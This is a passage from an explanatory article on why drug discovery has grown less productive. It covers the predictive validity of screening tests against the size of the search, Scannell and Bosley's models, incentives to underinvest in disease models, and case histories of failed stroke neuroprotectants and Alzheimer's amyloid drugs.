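| 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.75 | 1.95 | 2.12 |
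| 0.5 | 1.62 | 2.19 | 2.43 | 2.65 |
| 0.8 | 2.59 | 3.51 | 3.89 | 4.24 |

With 100,000 candidates, raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 lifts the expected true value from 1.75 to 2.19. To get the same result without improving the test, the company would need an m(N) of 5.48, which takes about 27 million candidates, or 270 times as many.

A better test can beat a larger search because m(N) grows very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of N. Going from 100,000 candidates to a million adds only about half a standard deviation to the top score, and at a ρ of 0.4, less than half of that gain is true value. Increasing ρ converts more of the whole top score into true value.

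The larger the search already is, the more it must grow to match a given improvement in ρ. The same improvement is equivalent to screening about 23 times as many candidates for a company that starts with 1,000, and about 80 times as many for one that starts with 10,000.

The benefit of a better test also depends on how success is measured. Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2022 that, with 10,000 candidates of which one in 1,000 is good, raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the PPV from 5% to 10%. Testing 40 times as many candidates would do the same. The factor is 40 rather than 80 because, with a worse test, true values vary more around their average, so a few extra candidates exceed a high threshold.

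Scannell and Bosley found that, when good candidates are rare, changing ρ by 0.1 often affects PPV more than changing throughput tenfold, and sometimes more than changing it 100-fold. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as experimental noise, if they could detect it at all.

### Several tests in a row

Companies normally use a series of tests. Scannell and Bosley modelled a case in which one candidate in ten is good, each test passes its top tenth, and all the tests correlate equally with one another and with the true value. With a perfect test, a company would have to examine ten candidates to find one good one. It would have to examine 14 with one test at a ρ of 0.9, 33 with two tests at 0.7, and 70 with three tests at 0.6. Those 70 contain about seven good candidates, so the three tests reject six of them. The single test at 0.9 also has a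 higher PPV than either series.

Adding a test can even lower the PPV. Suppose a binding assay and a cell assay both give high scores to greasy compounds, which tend to stick to many different proteins. If the cell assay is otherwise a poor predictor of how compounds work in patients, the compounds that pass both will include many that passed the binding assay only because they were greasy. For example, if the first test has a ρ of 0.5 and passes its top tenth, the candidates that pass have an average true value of 0.88. Adding a second test that correlates at 0.8 with the first but at only 0.1 with the true value lowers the average among candidates that pass both to about 0.63. A company could easily mistake the close agreement between the two tests for evidence that the candidates are good.

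Tests with unrelated errors are much more useful together. If a company averages the scores of k tests, each with the same ρ, and any two of the tests correlate at c, the predictive validity of the average is

ρ × √k ÷ √(1 + (k − 1) × c)

Twelve poor tests, each with a ρ of 0.3, would have a combined ρ of 0.74 if their errors were independent, in which case the correlation between any two tests, c, would be 0.09. If c were 0.5, their combined ρ would be only 0.41.

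Scannell had a case like this in mind when he told Lubroth about "uncorrelated wrongness". His company's compounds had done well in 12 blinded studies of nerve damage in macaques, pigs, rats and mice, from causes as different as a crushed spinal cord and normal ageing. Each model probably predicted human results poorly, but for different reasons. The reasoning is sound, though Scannell has a stake in the company. Studies of one family of compounds from one scientist's laboratory may also share more errors than the variety of species suggests.

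### When a larger search pays

Higher throughput can still help, but how much depends on ρ. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is good and a company goes from keeping the top thousandth of its candidates to keeping the top millionth. If ρ is 0.2, the PPV rises from 0.7% to 1.6%, so nearly every candidate that passes is still bad. If ρ is 0.8, the PPV rises from 26% to 92%.

Scannell and Bosley therefore advise companies to improve the test before they speed it up, and to speed it up only if this does not lower ρ much. The slogan that quality beats quantity is a little misleading, as Scannell acknowledged when he told Lubroth that it is best to have both.

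Computer methods that score more molecules against an existing laboratory model also increase N, but that model's ρ limits the benefit. In *The predictive validity crisis*, Scannell and Singh (2025) describe poor models as "false positive-generating devices" and argue that some early AI companies chose models because they suited machine learning, even though they resembled human disease less closely. A computer method that better predicted results in patients would instead raise ρ, which is more valuable.

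### What a better test could be worth

To estimate the financial value of predictive validity (ρ), Scannell and colleagues treated all the work before human trials as a single test and combined the model with the costs and pass rates of a typical large company's pipeline. A rise of 0.1 in ρ was worth tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars for each candidate that entered Phase I. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 was worth nearly as much as doubling the profit on every drug the company eventually sold. Getting one candidate to Phase I costs roughly $100 million, including the cost of failures.

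These values are probably too high. Scannell and colleagues set the profit per drug so that the base case would earn 11% a year, well above Deloitte's estimates of large companies' recent returns. They also held that profit constant as more drugs succeeded. This is reasonable if only one company has better tests, but if every company's tests improved, more good drugs would compete for the same patients and each would earn less. Scannell's consultancy has also sold advice to firms that market screening and disease models, and several of his co-authors work for such firms or own shares in them. None of this affects the mathematics, which anyone can check, but it is a reason for caution about the dollar figures.

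### How good models put themselves out of use

Small declines in ρ could also help explain Eroom's law. In the worked example, a fall in ρ from 0.50 to 0.33 would cancel the entire benefit of screening a million candidates instead of a thousand. Scannell and Bosley propose that predictive validity fell as a side effect of earlier successes in drug development.

In their account, companies abandon a good model once the drugs found with it have become cheap generics, as happened with the models of high blood pressure. A bad model never produces a drug good enough to end the search, so scientists keep using it for decades. The average quality of the models in use therefore declines even if no individual model gets worse.

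Models of stomach acid are the clearest example of successful models that were retired. Scannell and colleagues cite an analysis of about 10,000 drugs by Shih, Zhang and Aronov, who calculated success rates for each combination of drug mechanism and disease. Proton pump inhibitors, the acid-reducing drugs that followed cimetidine and its relatives, never failed against duodenal ulcers, while every drug failed in some other combinations. So success rates vary greatly between problems, but a mechanism may succeed because its target is right, not only because the test was good.

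Researchers hardly needed a laboratory model to find some early drugs. Scannell and Singh point out that doctors discovered every major class of antidepressant by giving compounds to people and watching what happened. Between the 1950s and the 1970s, chemists could often try a compound in patients soon after making it, so their test came close to measuring what they wanted to know. Ethical and safety rules later made this impossible, for good reasons. Losing early human testing would have lowered ρ too, even if no model had become obsolete.

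The hypothesis resembles the common complaint that the industry has already picked the low-hanging fruit. Scannell and Bosley had criticised that explanation as circular, since people usually judge how easy a drug was to find by how much it cost to find. In their own version, the easy targets are diseases with good models. In principle, someone could rate the models for each disease without looking at how the drugs turned out, then check whether companies stopped working on the diseases with the best ratings. Nobody seems to have done this across the industry.

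Scannell and Bosley also used a simulation to connect the hypothesis to academic science, where many published results have failed to replicate. They gave each model a signal related to human disease, an irrelevant signal of its own and some random noise. Models with a strong disease signal tended to predict patients' responses and to produce the same result when a test was repeated, so retiring them left models whose results were harder to repeat. If the hypothesis is right, reproducibility should have declined along with productivity, but small samples and the pressure to publish could also explain failed replications.

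### Why companies underinvest in better models

Companies have less incentive to pay for a small gain in ρ than its value would suggest, partly because the benefits leak to competitors. A company can patent a new molecule, often with little evidence that it works. But a better disease model mostly produces knowledge, and rivals learn much of it for free when the company publishes trial results or its staff change jobs. As Scannell explained to Lubroth, cancer researchers told him they knew their models were poor. But if they built a better one and used it to find a target, competitors would learn the target from the first published human data and could make their own drugs against it. Similarly, the cell system behind the hepatitis C drugs created enormous value, but most of the profit went to the companies that sold the drugs.

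Scannell and colleagues support this with stock prices. In March 2022, the ten largest contract research companies, which run tests and trials for others, were together worth about 7.5% as much as the ten largest drug companies. The comparison is weak evidence because contract research companies mostly do routine work that would earn modest profits in any case.

Individual scientists have their own reasons not to challenge bad models. Those who know a model best often know its faults, but if they say it is bad, they may lose the programme that depends on it. In universities, a careful study of whether one strain of mouse responds to drugs as patients do takes years and rarely advances a career. Few people even ask for such evidence. Scannell and colleagues cite a review of 28 investigator brochures, the documents that brief doctors before a first human trial. Fewer than a third of the brochures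 gave any reason for the choice of animal model, and none compared it with the alternatives.

They think changing patent law would be very difficult and might not work. They prefer consortia in which companies with a large share of the projects in a field pay jointly for better models, so that no company has to bear the cost for its rivals. Public money is another possibility, though academic laboratories are poorly suited to maintaining and calibrating a model for years.

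These incentives can explain why better models are scarce, but they alone cannot explain a decline. Knowledge also leaked to competitors in 1960, yet companies used good models then. Explaining why the industry came to depend on inventing new models also requires the retirement hypothesis, or something like it. Companies do care about predictive validity, and many now want human genetic evidence for a target before they invest. Projects with such evidence have been about twice as likely to succeed.

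### Putting a value on a better decision

In *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, Mellnik and Scannell (2025) blame part of the underinvestment on how companies value their projects. The standard method multiplies the expected reward by the chance of passing every stage, then subtracts the cost of each stage multiplied by the chance of reaching it. It uses only a trial's cost, its timing and the share of candidates that pass. It therefore gives the same value to two Phase II trials that match on all three, even if one measures the disease well and the other mostly measures placebo effects.

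Their alternative separates the observed result of a test, the result it would give without sampling error, and the drug's real capacity to succeed. The correlation between the last two is the test's predictive validity. Scannell gave Lubroth a simpler version, in which the chance of passing a stage is the chance that the drug is good and passes plus the chance that it is bad and passes. A company can then follow both good and bad candidates through the later stages.

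Mellnik and Scannell illustrate this with a candidate that starts with a 5% chance of earning more than an alternative investment. They chose pass rates similar to published ones. In one version, ρ is 0.50, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.80 at the four stages, and in the other it is zero at all four.

| Stage | Share that passes | Chance of a good return after passing, useful tests | Chance of a good return after passing, useless tests |
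|---|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | 68.7% | 6.3% | 5% |
| Phase I | 54.0% | 10.6% | 5% |
| Phase II | 33.5% | 24.2% | 5% |
| Phase III and FDA review | 61.1% | 38.4% | 5% |

In both versions, 7.6% of candidates pass all four stages, so the standard method would give the two programmes the same value. But a drug that passes the useful tests is nearly eight times as likely to pay off as one that passes the tests in the other version.

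In this example, candidates chosen by useless laboratory tests should fail more often in Phase II, but the pass rates stay the same because the method has users set them separately for each stage. Mellnik and Scannell criticise the standard method for not linking each pass rate to the next. Their own model links the stages through the drug's underlying quality, but users still have to adjust the later pass rates themselves.

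The gains from improving a test can shrink as the test gets better. In a single-stage example, Mellnik and Scannell found that the chance of a good return increased by 18% when ρ rose from 0.1 to 0.2, but by only 1.5% when it rose from 0.8 to 0.9. This differs from the earlier result, that quality and quantity reinforce each other, because the trial here is lenient. It passes 39% of candidates, when only about 2% are good enough. Even a perfect test that passed 39% would have a PPV of about 6%, so a company also needs to pass fewer candidates to benefit fully from a very accurate test.

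*Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, a 2022 study co-authored by Scannell, applied the same thinking to a device that uses human liver cells to detect toxic drugs. It modelled safety and efficacy failures separately, which is necessary because a better liver test can prevent only safety failures.

### How far the argument holds

The greatest practical weakness is that almost nobody has measured ρ. A proper measurement would require testing a broad sample of candidates in patients, including those with bad scores, but companies test only the ones with good scores. It would also require an impractical number of drugs. To distinguish a ρ of 0.4 from one of 0.5 with the usual statistical standards, using separate sets of drugs, a company would need human results for about 1,000 drugs per test, which is roughly Scannell and Bosley's figure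 for all approved drug molecules.

Researchers who study animal models describe the same problem. *Evaluation of animal models of neurobehavioral disorders* notes that where existing treatments are poor, there are too few effective drugs to check a model against. Polyglutamine diseases, a group of inherited brain disorders that includes Huntington's disease, are an extreme case. The drugs that had reached patients had all helped one widely used strain of mouse, but none had done much for people. *Mouse Models of Polyglutamine Diseases* nevertheless describes the models' predictive validity as "still unknown". This is correct if predictive validity means the correlation between results in mice and results in patients. If every drug tested in people did well in mice and badly in patients, the results don't vary enough to calculate a correlation.

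Partial measurements are possible. *Assessing Scientific Soundness and Translational Value of Animal Studies on DPP4 Inhibitors* compared the effects of the same diabetes drugs in animals and people, and found that the main obstacle was access to the data. Scannell and colleagues recommend structured expert judgement, using a scorecard that rates how closely a model matches the human disease, how its measurements compare with those in trials and how carefully scientists run the experiments. The scorecard should also state the model's domain of validity, meaning the diseases or patients to which its results apply. A scorecard may identify very bad models, but it seems unlikely to detect a difference of 0.1.

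The result also depends on how well the test works for the highest-scoring candidates. In a normal distribution with a fixed correlation, the relation between score and true value is the same for the top millionth of candidates as for the average ones. In real assays, it may be weaker at the top. Suppose one compound in 10,000 interferes with an assay's chemistry and gets a top score whatever it does to the target. A screen of 1,000 compounds will probably contain none of these, but a screen of a million will contain about 100, and they will take roughly the top hundred places. Chemists run extra tests to remove such compounds, but until they do, the top-scoring compound from a larger search can be worse than the one from a smaller search.

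The model could also understate the value of a large search. If a few candidates are far better than a normal distribution would predict, a large search may find them even with a mediocre test. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and got results that were often similar and sometimes different. So ρ matters under other distributions too, but exchange rates such as 40 or 270 to one are only illustrations.

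The model also assumes a fixed set of candidates, whereas the design-make-test loop keeps adding new ones. Predictive validity still matters, because each round moves the compounds towards whatever scores well in the test. But ρ may fall over successive rounds if chemists use up the improvements that help in both the test and the patient and are left with those that help only in the test.

The claim that ρ declined over the decades is an inference from falling productivity, but success rates alone cannot show whether the tests got worse or the task got harder. If one in 1,000 candidates is good, a test with a ρ of 0.5 that keeps the top one in 10,000 has a PPV of about 10%. The PPV drops to about 2% if ρ falls to 0.3. It also drops to about 2% if ρ stays at 0.5 but good candidates become ten times rarer because older drugs have raised the standard.

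Reviews of why individual drugs failed help only a little. *The role of mouse tumour models in the discovery and development* cites a 2014 review in which the most common reason cancer drugs failed to work was either the lack of a validated laboratory model or an unclear link between the target and the disease. Only the first is clearly a fault in the model.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Between DiMasi's 1991 and 2016 studies, the laboratory cost of each approved drug rose about 3.7-fold because success rates fell and laboratory spending per candidate rose. A fall in ρ could in principle account for all of that increase. But the full cost of a drug rose about sixfold, partly because each candidate's trials became more expensive. Worse laboratory tests do not directly explain the more expensive trials, although a drug with a weak effect does need a larger trial to show that it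 works.

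## Case histories: stroke and Alzheimer's disease

Stroke is one of the few diseases with both thousands of published animal results and dozens of large human trials to compare. Alzheimer's disease has fewer of both, but its failures are easier to trace to a particular idea because companies based much of their work on a single theory. In both fields, many drugs helped rodents but did little or nothing for patients. Careless experiments or late treatment could produce this record, though people often cite it as proof that animal models do not work.

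### Protecting the brain after a stroke

Most strokes are ischaemic, meaning that a clot has blocked an artery supplying the brain. Cells at the centre of the affected area die within minutes, while the tissue around them gets too little blood to work but enough to survive for some hours. Doctors can save some of this tissue by dissolving the clot with alteplase or pulling it out through a thin tube (thrombectomy). Neuroprotection aims instead to make the starved cells survive longer. For example, dying neurons release a lot of glutamate, which makes their neighbours take in too much calcium and die as well. A drug that blocks glutamate receptors might stop the damage from spreading.

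To test such a drug, a scientist typically anaesthetises a rat or mouse and pushes a nylon thread up an artery in its neck until the thread blocks the middle cerebral artery. The scientist leaves the thread in place or removes it after an hour or two. A few days later, the scientist kills the animal, stains slices of its brain with a dye that colours living tissue, and measures the dead area, called the infarct. A drug works in this model if treated animals have smaller infarcts than untreated ones.

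O'Collins, Macleod and colleagues (2006), in *1,026 Experimental Treatments in Acute Stroke*, collected results published from 1957 to 2003. Treatments beat the control in 62% of results from animals with one blocked artery, in 70% of results from animals whose whole brain had lost its blood supply, and in 74% of results from cell cultures. Success was therefore most common in the tests that least resembled a human stroke. (*Neuroprotection for Stroke*, a later review, describes about two-thirds of the drugs as superior to control, but the original figures are shares of results, and one drug can have dozens.)

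Of the 1,026 treatments, 114 had reached patients. About 500 treatments reportedly helped animals, but by 2010 only aspirin and very early alteplase had proved effective in patients (van der Worp, Howells and colleagues, 2010, *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?*). Both drugs act on clots, so neither is neuroprotective in the narrow sense.

*Analysis of early phase and subsequent phase III stroke studies of neuroprotectants* found 46 Phase III trials of 34 treatments. The treatment made no significant difference in 43 trials, did harm in two, and helped in one, but a larger trial soon contradicted that positive result. If all the treatments were useless, 46 trials would still produce about one positive result by chance at the usual threshold for significance. If each of the 34 treatments had had even a 10% chance of working, the probability that all would fail would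 be only about 3%.

Animal results had little to do with which treatments reached patients. The treatments given to patients shrank infarcts in animals by an average of 31%, compared with 24% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. For 51% of the treatments given to patients, the first report of human use came before the first published test in animals with one blocked artery. Scannell told Lubroth that nearly everything that fails in people presumably worked well in mice and cell lines beforehand. Unless companies had many unpublished results, that is untrue of many stroke treatments, and their failure cannot be blamed on an animal model that nobody had used to choose them.

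The model also did badly with alteplase, the one clot-dissolving drug that works. Alteplase reduced infarcts by an average of only 4% across 86 studies. A hamster study in which it increased the damage by 1,250% appears to account for much of the low average, but even without that study the average would be about 19%, well below that of many drugs that later failed. One reason is that alteplase cannot dissolve the nylon thread that blocks the artery in the thread model. It tends to do better when scientists block the artery with a real clot, so the thread model is not valid for testing clot-dissolving drugs, the most useful kind of stroke drug.

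### NXY-059

After the early failures, a group of academic and company scientists called the Stroke Therapy Academic Industry Roundtable (STAIR) published standards in 1999 for the animal evidence a stroke drug should have before human trials. The group recommended testing drugs in more than one laboratory, at several doses and with realistic delays before treatment, and measuring behaviour as well as infarct size.

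NXY-059, a drug that AstraZeneca developed to neutralize free radicals, seemed to meet these standards better than almost anything else. O'Collins and colleagues gave it 10 out of 10 on their own version of the criteria. It had reduced infarcts by an average of 43% and outperformed the control in 24 of 29 comparisons. They suspected that companies had been taking the wrong drugs into trials, and singled out NXY-059 and body cooling as treatments with both large effects and broad evidence.

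The first large trial, SAINT I, enrolled about 1,700 patients. Those who received the drug had slightly less disability at three months, but the difference was only just statistically significant, and a second main measure, a neurological examination, showed no benefit. AstraZeneca abandoned the drug after SAINT II, a trial of about 3,300 patients, found no benefit.

*Evidence for the Efficacy of NXY-059 in Experimental Focal Cerebral Ischaemia* (Macleod, van der Worp and colleagues, 2008) re-examined the drug's animal studies. Nine publications reported infarct size in a total of 408 animals. The drug's benefit was much smaller in the more careful experiments and in less healthy animals.

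| Feature of the experiment | Infarct reduction with the feature | Infarct reduction without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists reported assigning animals to treatment at random | 20.3% | 52.8% |
| Scientists did not know which animals would get the drug when they blocked the artery | 25.1% | 54.0% |
| Animals had high blood pressure | 17.6% | 47.8% |

This could happen without dishonesty. The thread blocks the artery better in some animals than in others, and a scientist who knows which animal will get the drug may place the thread slightly differently or exclude an animal because the procedure seems to have gone wrong. But only three of the nine publications reported random assignment, and the same few studies may account for more than one row of the table. Hiding the treatment from whoever measured the infarct made no significant difference.

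The patients also differed from the animals. In SAINT II, 77% of patients had a history of high blood pressure, compared with 7% of the animals. Treatment began after an average of 228 minutes in the trial and a median of 145 minutes in the animals. Rabbits given the drug within about an hour behaved better afterwards, but those given it after three hours did not.

Poor experiments, unrepresentative animals and late treatment could each have caused the failure, and the trials cannot separate their effects. But someone who had looked only at the animal evidence from randomised experiments, hypertensive animals and treatment delays of more than three hours would have expected a small benefit or none. At least for NXY-059, the failure seems to have been due more to how people interpreted the animal results than to the use of rats.

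### How much bias inflated the animal results

In *Publication Bias in Reports of Animal Stroke Studies Leads to Major Overstatement*, Sena, van der Worp and colleagues (2010) looked for unpublished experiments. They used a database covering 16 treatments, 1,359 experiments and nearly 20,000 animals. Only 2% of the publications reported no significant effect at all.

Their method assumes that imprecise experiments should overestimate the true effect about as often as they underestimate it. If a graph contains many imprecise experiments with large benefits and few with small benefits or harm, the missing ones were probably never published. Adding estimates for the 214 experiments that seemed to be missing lowered the average infarct reduction from 31.3% to 23.8%, and the figure for oestrogens from 26.7% to 11.9%. Other problems can also make such a graph lopsided, and the method can miss real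 gaps. It found none for NXY-059, although a later review uncovered four unpublished experiments, two of which had shown no effect.

The evidence on randomisation and blinding is less consistent than the NXY-059 figures suggest. *Prof Benchie and Dr Athena* cites an analysis of 290 emergency medicine studies, in which those without randomisation or blinding had about five times the odds of a significant result. But van der Worp and colleagues report that in a pooled analysis of 13 reviews of stroke treatments, covering 15,635 animals, only one of these safeguards had a clear effect. Experiments showed larger benefits when scientists had not concealed which animals would be treated.

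Bias therefore explains part of the gap between animals and people, but probably not all of it. An average effect of 24% is still substantial, though it may do little for a patient. Animal experiments usually measure the size of the infarct after one to three days, while human trials measure disability after three months, and infarct size and disability are only moderately related in people.

Many of the trials were also too small to detect a modest benefit. The median Phase III trial had about 670 patients. If 40% of untreated patients recover well and a drug raises this to 45%, a trial of that size has about a 25% chance of detecting the improvement. It would need about 3,000 patients for an 80% chance. Some of the 43 neutral results could therefore be false negatives, though SAINT II was large enough to make that unlikely for NXY-059.

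Sena, Wheble and colleagues (2007), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Tirilazad*, had considered the same possibilities for tirilazad, another free-radical drug, which reduced infarcts by about a third in 544 animals but failed in patients. The animal studies could have been wrong, the trials could have been wrong, or both could have been right about different conditions. Van der Worp and colleagues illustrate the third possibility with animal studies of five drugs that had also failed in patients. Treatment in those studies began a median of ten minutes after the artery closed, and almost no patient can get to a hospital, have a brain scan and receive a drug that quickly.

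### Stroke research since SAINT II

The US National Institutes of Health responded by funding the Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network (SPAN), in which six laboratories ran animal experiments much like clinical trials (Lyden et al., 2023). The laboratories assigned 2,615 mice and rats to treatment at random, hid the treatments from everyone involved, and included old, obese and hypertensive animals. They tested six treatments that already had encouraging published results, and only uric acid passed.

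Five of the six treatments in SPAN failed, which suggests that better experiments would have removed many candidates before they reached patients. SPAN provides less evidence about whether the treatments that pass would work in patients. An earlier Spanish trial gave uric acid, the one that passed, to about 200 patients, and 39% of them recovered well, compared with 33% on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

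Nerinetide had better animal evidence than most stroke drugs. It interferes with the signaling that glutamate triggers inside neurons, and it had shrunk infarcts in macaques, whose folded brains resemble human brains more than rat brains do. In the ESCAPE-NA1 trial, 1,105 patients received nerinetide or placebo during thrombectomy, and the drug showed no overall benefit. Among patients who had not received alteplase, however, 59% of those given nerinetide became independent, compared with 50% on placebo. A good explanation was that alteplase produces an enzyme that cuts nerinetide apart.

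A second trial, ESCAPE-NEXT, therefore excluded patients who had received alteplase. About 45% of patients in each group became independent. Another trial, FRONTIER, had paramedics give the drug within three hours of the first symptoms, often before reaching hospital, and also found no overall benefit. Late treatment is a much less plausible explanation here than it was for NXY-059. As with SAINT I, researchers tried to confirm a promising result from one trial and failed.

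Supporters of neuroprotection reply that most of the older trials took place before thrombectomy was common. A drug can hardly protect tissue that blood does not reach, and in many rodent experiments the scientist restores the flow by removing the thread. The rodent model may therefore best represent patients who have a thrombectomy. The argument is reasonable, but alteplase also restores blood flow, and *Combining Neuroprotection With Reperfusion in Acute Ischemic Stroke* reports no benefit from NXY-059 among patients given alteplase, of whom 43.0% became independent with NXY-059 and 42.4% without it.

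Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-informed neuroprotection in acute ischemic stroke treated with thrombectomy*, pooled nine trials of six drugs in 4,420 patients who had thrombectomy. About 30 more patients per thousand became independent with the drugs than without them (uncertainty range 2 to 61), but most other measures showed no clear benefit. A single trial would need almost 9,000 patients to detect an effect of that size reliably, which helps explain why the field has neither confirmed nor ruled it out.

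Doctors in China already use neuroprotective drugs, including butylphthalide, approved there in 2002, and edaravone dexborneol, a combination of a free-radical scavenger and an anti-inflammatory compound, approved in 2020. In a trial of 1,216 patients who also had treatment to restore blood flow, 57% had a favourable outcome on butylphthalide and 44% on placebo. In another large trial, 67% had a favourable outcome on edaravone dexborneol and 59% on edaravone alone. These results contradict the claim that no neuroprotective drug works in people. But butylphthalide's improvement of 13 percentage points is more than four times the pooled effect that Wang and colleagues found, and after SAINT I and nerinetide it seems wise to wait for large confirmatory trials in other countries.

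### The amyloid hypothesis and its mice

The brains of people with Alzheimer's disease contain plaques, which are clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid beta, and tangles of another protein, tau. The amyloid hypothesis, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out in 1992, holds that a build-up of amyloid beta starts the disease and that tangles, cell death and dementia follow.

The main evidence that amyloid beta causes Alzheimer's disease comes from human genetics. Two enzymes, beta-secretase and gamma-secretase, cut amyloid beta out of a larger protein. Rare mutations in the gene for that protein, or in the genes for part of gamma-secretase, cause dementia in middle age. People with Down's syndrome carry an extra copy of the gene for the larger protein and usually develop plaques by their forties. A rare variant found in Iceland reduces amyloid production and protects against the disease.

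From the mid-1990s, scientists gave mice human genes with mutations that cause early-onset Alzheimer's disease. The Tg2576 mouse, from 1996, makes several times the normal amount of the amyloid precursor and develops plaques and memory problems within about a year, whereas patients have usually had plaques for fifteen years or more before anyone notices a symptom. Such mice reproduce amyloid buildup, which the amyloid hypothesis treats as the first step of the disease, but most strains develop no tau tangles and lose few neurons. They also carry mutations responsible for under 1% of human cases.

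Kathleen Zahs and Karen Ashe, whose group created the Tg2576 mouse, argued in 2010 that these mice represent the stage of Alzheimer's disease before symptoms appear. On that view, a drug that helps the mice might prevent the disease but should not be expected to treat it. But companies mostly tested the drugs in people who already had dementia.

### Drugs that failed or did harm

Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong (2014), in *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline*, counted 413 trials of 244 compounds between 2002 and 2012. One compound, memantine, won approval, for a failure rate of 99.6%. Memantine treats symptoms, and German doctors had prescribed it since the 1980s. Even at the 4.7% success rate of cancer drugs, about 11 of the 244 compounds would have reached the market.

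In 1999 scientists at Elan vaccinated mice with amyloid beta and prevented most of their plaques. A trial in patients followed, but Elan stopped the injections in 2002 after 6% of the vaccinated patients developed inflammation of the brain, which the mouse experiments had not predicted. Doctors later examined the brains of several participants who had died. The vaccine had worked against plaques in people, as it had in mice, and had almost entirely cleared them from some of the brains. Yet those patients had still progressed to severe dementia.

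Companies also tried to block the enzymes that produce amyloid beta. Semagacestat, which blocks gamma-secretase, made patients worse. Over 76 weeks, scores for daily activities fell by 12.6 points in patients on the higher dose and 9.0 points in those on placebo. Patients on semagacestat also had more skin cancers and infections. Verubecestat, which blocks beta-secretase, cut amyloid beta in the spinal fluid by more than 60%, but it did not help people with dementia. At the higher dose, it worsened decline in people at an earlier stage of the disease.

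Both enzymes cut many other proteins that cells need, so these trials are weaker evidence against the amyloid hypothesis than they appear. They do show that the mice were a poor guide to the right dose. But there were some warnings. Mice without beta-secretase have defective insulation around their nerves, which suggested that strongly blocking the enzyme might do harm.

The first antibodies did no better. Bapineuzumab caused brain swelling, which limited the dose, and it failed in two trials with more than 2,400 patients. Among participants who had brain scans, 36% of those without the APOE4 gene variant, the main genetic risk factor, had no significant amyloid, so many of them probably did not have Alzheimer's disease. Solanezumab, which binds loose amyloid beta and clears few plaques, failed in three large trials in people with dementia and in a fourth in people who had plaques but no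 symptoms.

Biogen stopped two identical trials of a third antibody, aducanumab, in 2019 because they seemed certain to fail, then found a small benefit in one of them when more data arrived. The FDA approved the drug in 2021 because it reduced plaques, against the advice of its own expert committee, and Biogen withdrew it in 2024.

### Lecanemab and donanemab

Two later antibodies cleared most of the plaques and slowed decline. Their makers enrolled people with mild symptoms and used scans or spinal fluid to confirm that they had amyloid. The trials measured decline with the CDR-SB, a scale from 0 to 18 on which higher scores mean worse dementia. A clinician interviews the patient and a relative, then rates memory, judgement, self-care and other abilities. The trial of donanemab, one of the two antibodies, used a different scale as its primary measure but also reported CDR-SB scores.

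| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Clarity AD | TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 |
| Participants | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Treatment | Infusion every two weeks for 18 months | Infusion every four weeks for up to 72 weeks, stopping once the plaques had cleared |
| Average decline on placebo | 1.66 points | 2.42 points |
| Average decline on the drug | 1.21 points | 1.72 points |
| Difference | 0.45 points (27%) | 0.70 points (29%) |
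| Brain swelling, drug against placebo | 12.6% against 1.7% | 24.0% against 2.1% |
| Small bleeds in or around the brain, drug against placebo | 17.3% against 9.0% | 31.4% against 13.6% |

Most people with swelling had no symptoms, but some became seriously ill, and donanemab's investigators linked three deaths to the drug. The risk is highest in people with two copies of APOE4, about a third of whom had swelling on lecanemab. The European Medicines Agency rejected lecanemab in 2024, then recommended it only for people with one copy or none.

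Critics argue that patients and families could not notice the benefit. Andrews and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a decline becomes meaningful at about 1 point on this scale for people with mild impairment and 1.6 points for those with mild dementia, and both antibodies had smaller effects than that. But these thresholds describe a change in one person, and people on placebo in the lecanemab trial declined by only 1.66 points on average over 18 months. A drug would have had to slow that decline by 60% to produce a difference of 1 point.

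Time may be a fairer measure of benefit. Patients on lecanemab lost 1.21 points in 18 months. At a steady pace, patients on placebo would have lost that much in about 13 months, so the drug delayed decline by about five months. The same calculation for donanemab gives about five months. If the delay keeps growing with longer treatment, it could matter a great deal. If it stays at five months, many patients might reasonably decide it is not worth regular infusions, repeated scans and a risk of bleeding.

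Another objection is that patients and relatives may have guessed from side effects who was getting the drug. In the lecanemab trial, infusion reactions affected 26% of patients on the drug and 7% on placebo. Together with the swelling, these reactions could have revealed the treatment to perhaps an extra 30% of patients on the drug. To explain the whole difference between the groups, those patients' ratings would have had to improve by about 1.5 points each, nearly as much as the average patient on placebo declined. Guessing could plausibly have inflated the effect, but it probably doesn't account for all of it.

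### The dispute over amyloid

Defenders of the amyloid hypothesis can readily explain the failures. The secretase inhibitors disrupted other proteins, bapineuzumab's dose was too low, and solanezumab left the plaques in place. When later antibodies removed most of the amyloid from people confirmed to have it, decline slowed in two large trials. Donanemab also worked better in people with less tau, slowing their decline by 36% on the same scale, as one would expect if amyloid starts a process that later continues without it. Human genetics also supports this account, which is true of few other theories of common brain diseases.

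Researchers can explain away almost any failure of an amyloid drug by saying that treatment began too late. Drugs that clear most of the plaques slow decline by only about 30%, so amyloid may be only one contributor by the time symptoms appear, or it may be an early cause that has already done its damage. Treating people who have plaques but no symptoms could help distinguish these explanations. If amyloid drives the disease, removing it at that stage should delay dementia by much more than five months.

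There is a hint of this in families with the rare mutations. Bateman and colleagues reported in 2025 that another antibody, gantenerumab, roughly halved the risk of symptoms in the 22 people who had taken it longest. The comparison was not randomised, and with so few people the result could be due to chance. Two much larger trials, AHEAD 3-45 with lecanemab and TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 with donanemab, were designed to test early treatment in the general population. If both clearly failed, the hypothesis would be hard to defend.

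Experiments in mice correctly showed that antibodies could clear plaques, but they were a poor test of whether clearing plaques would restore a patient's memory, because the mice lacked most of what destroys memory in patients. The early trials also treated some people too late, at too low a dose, or for a disease they did not have.

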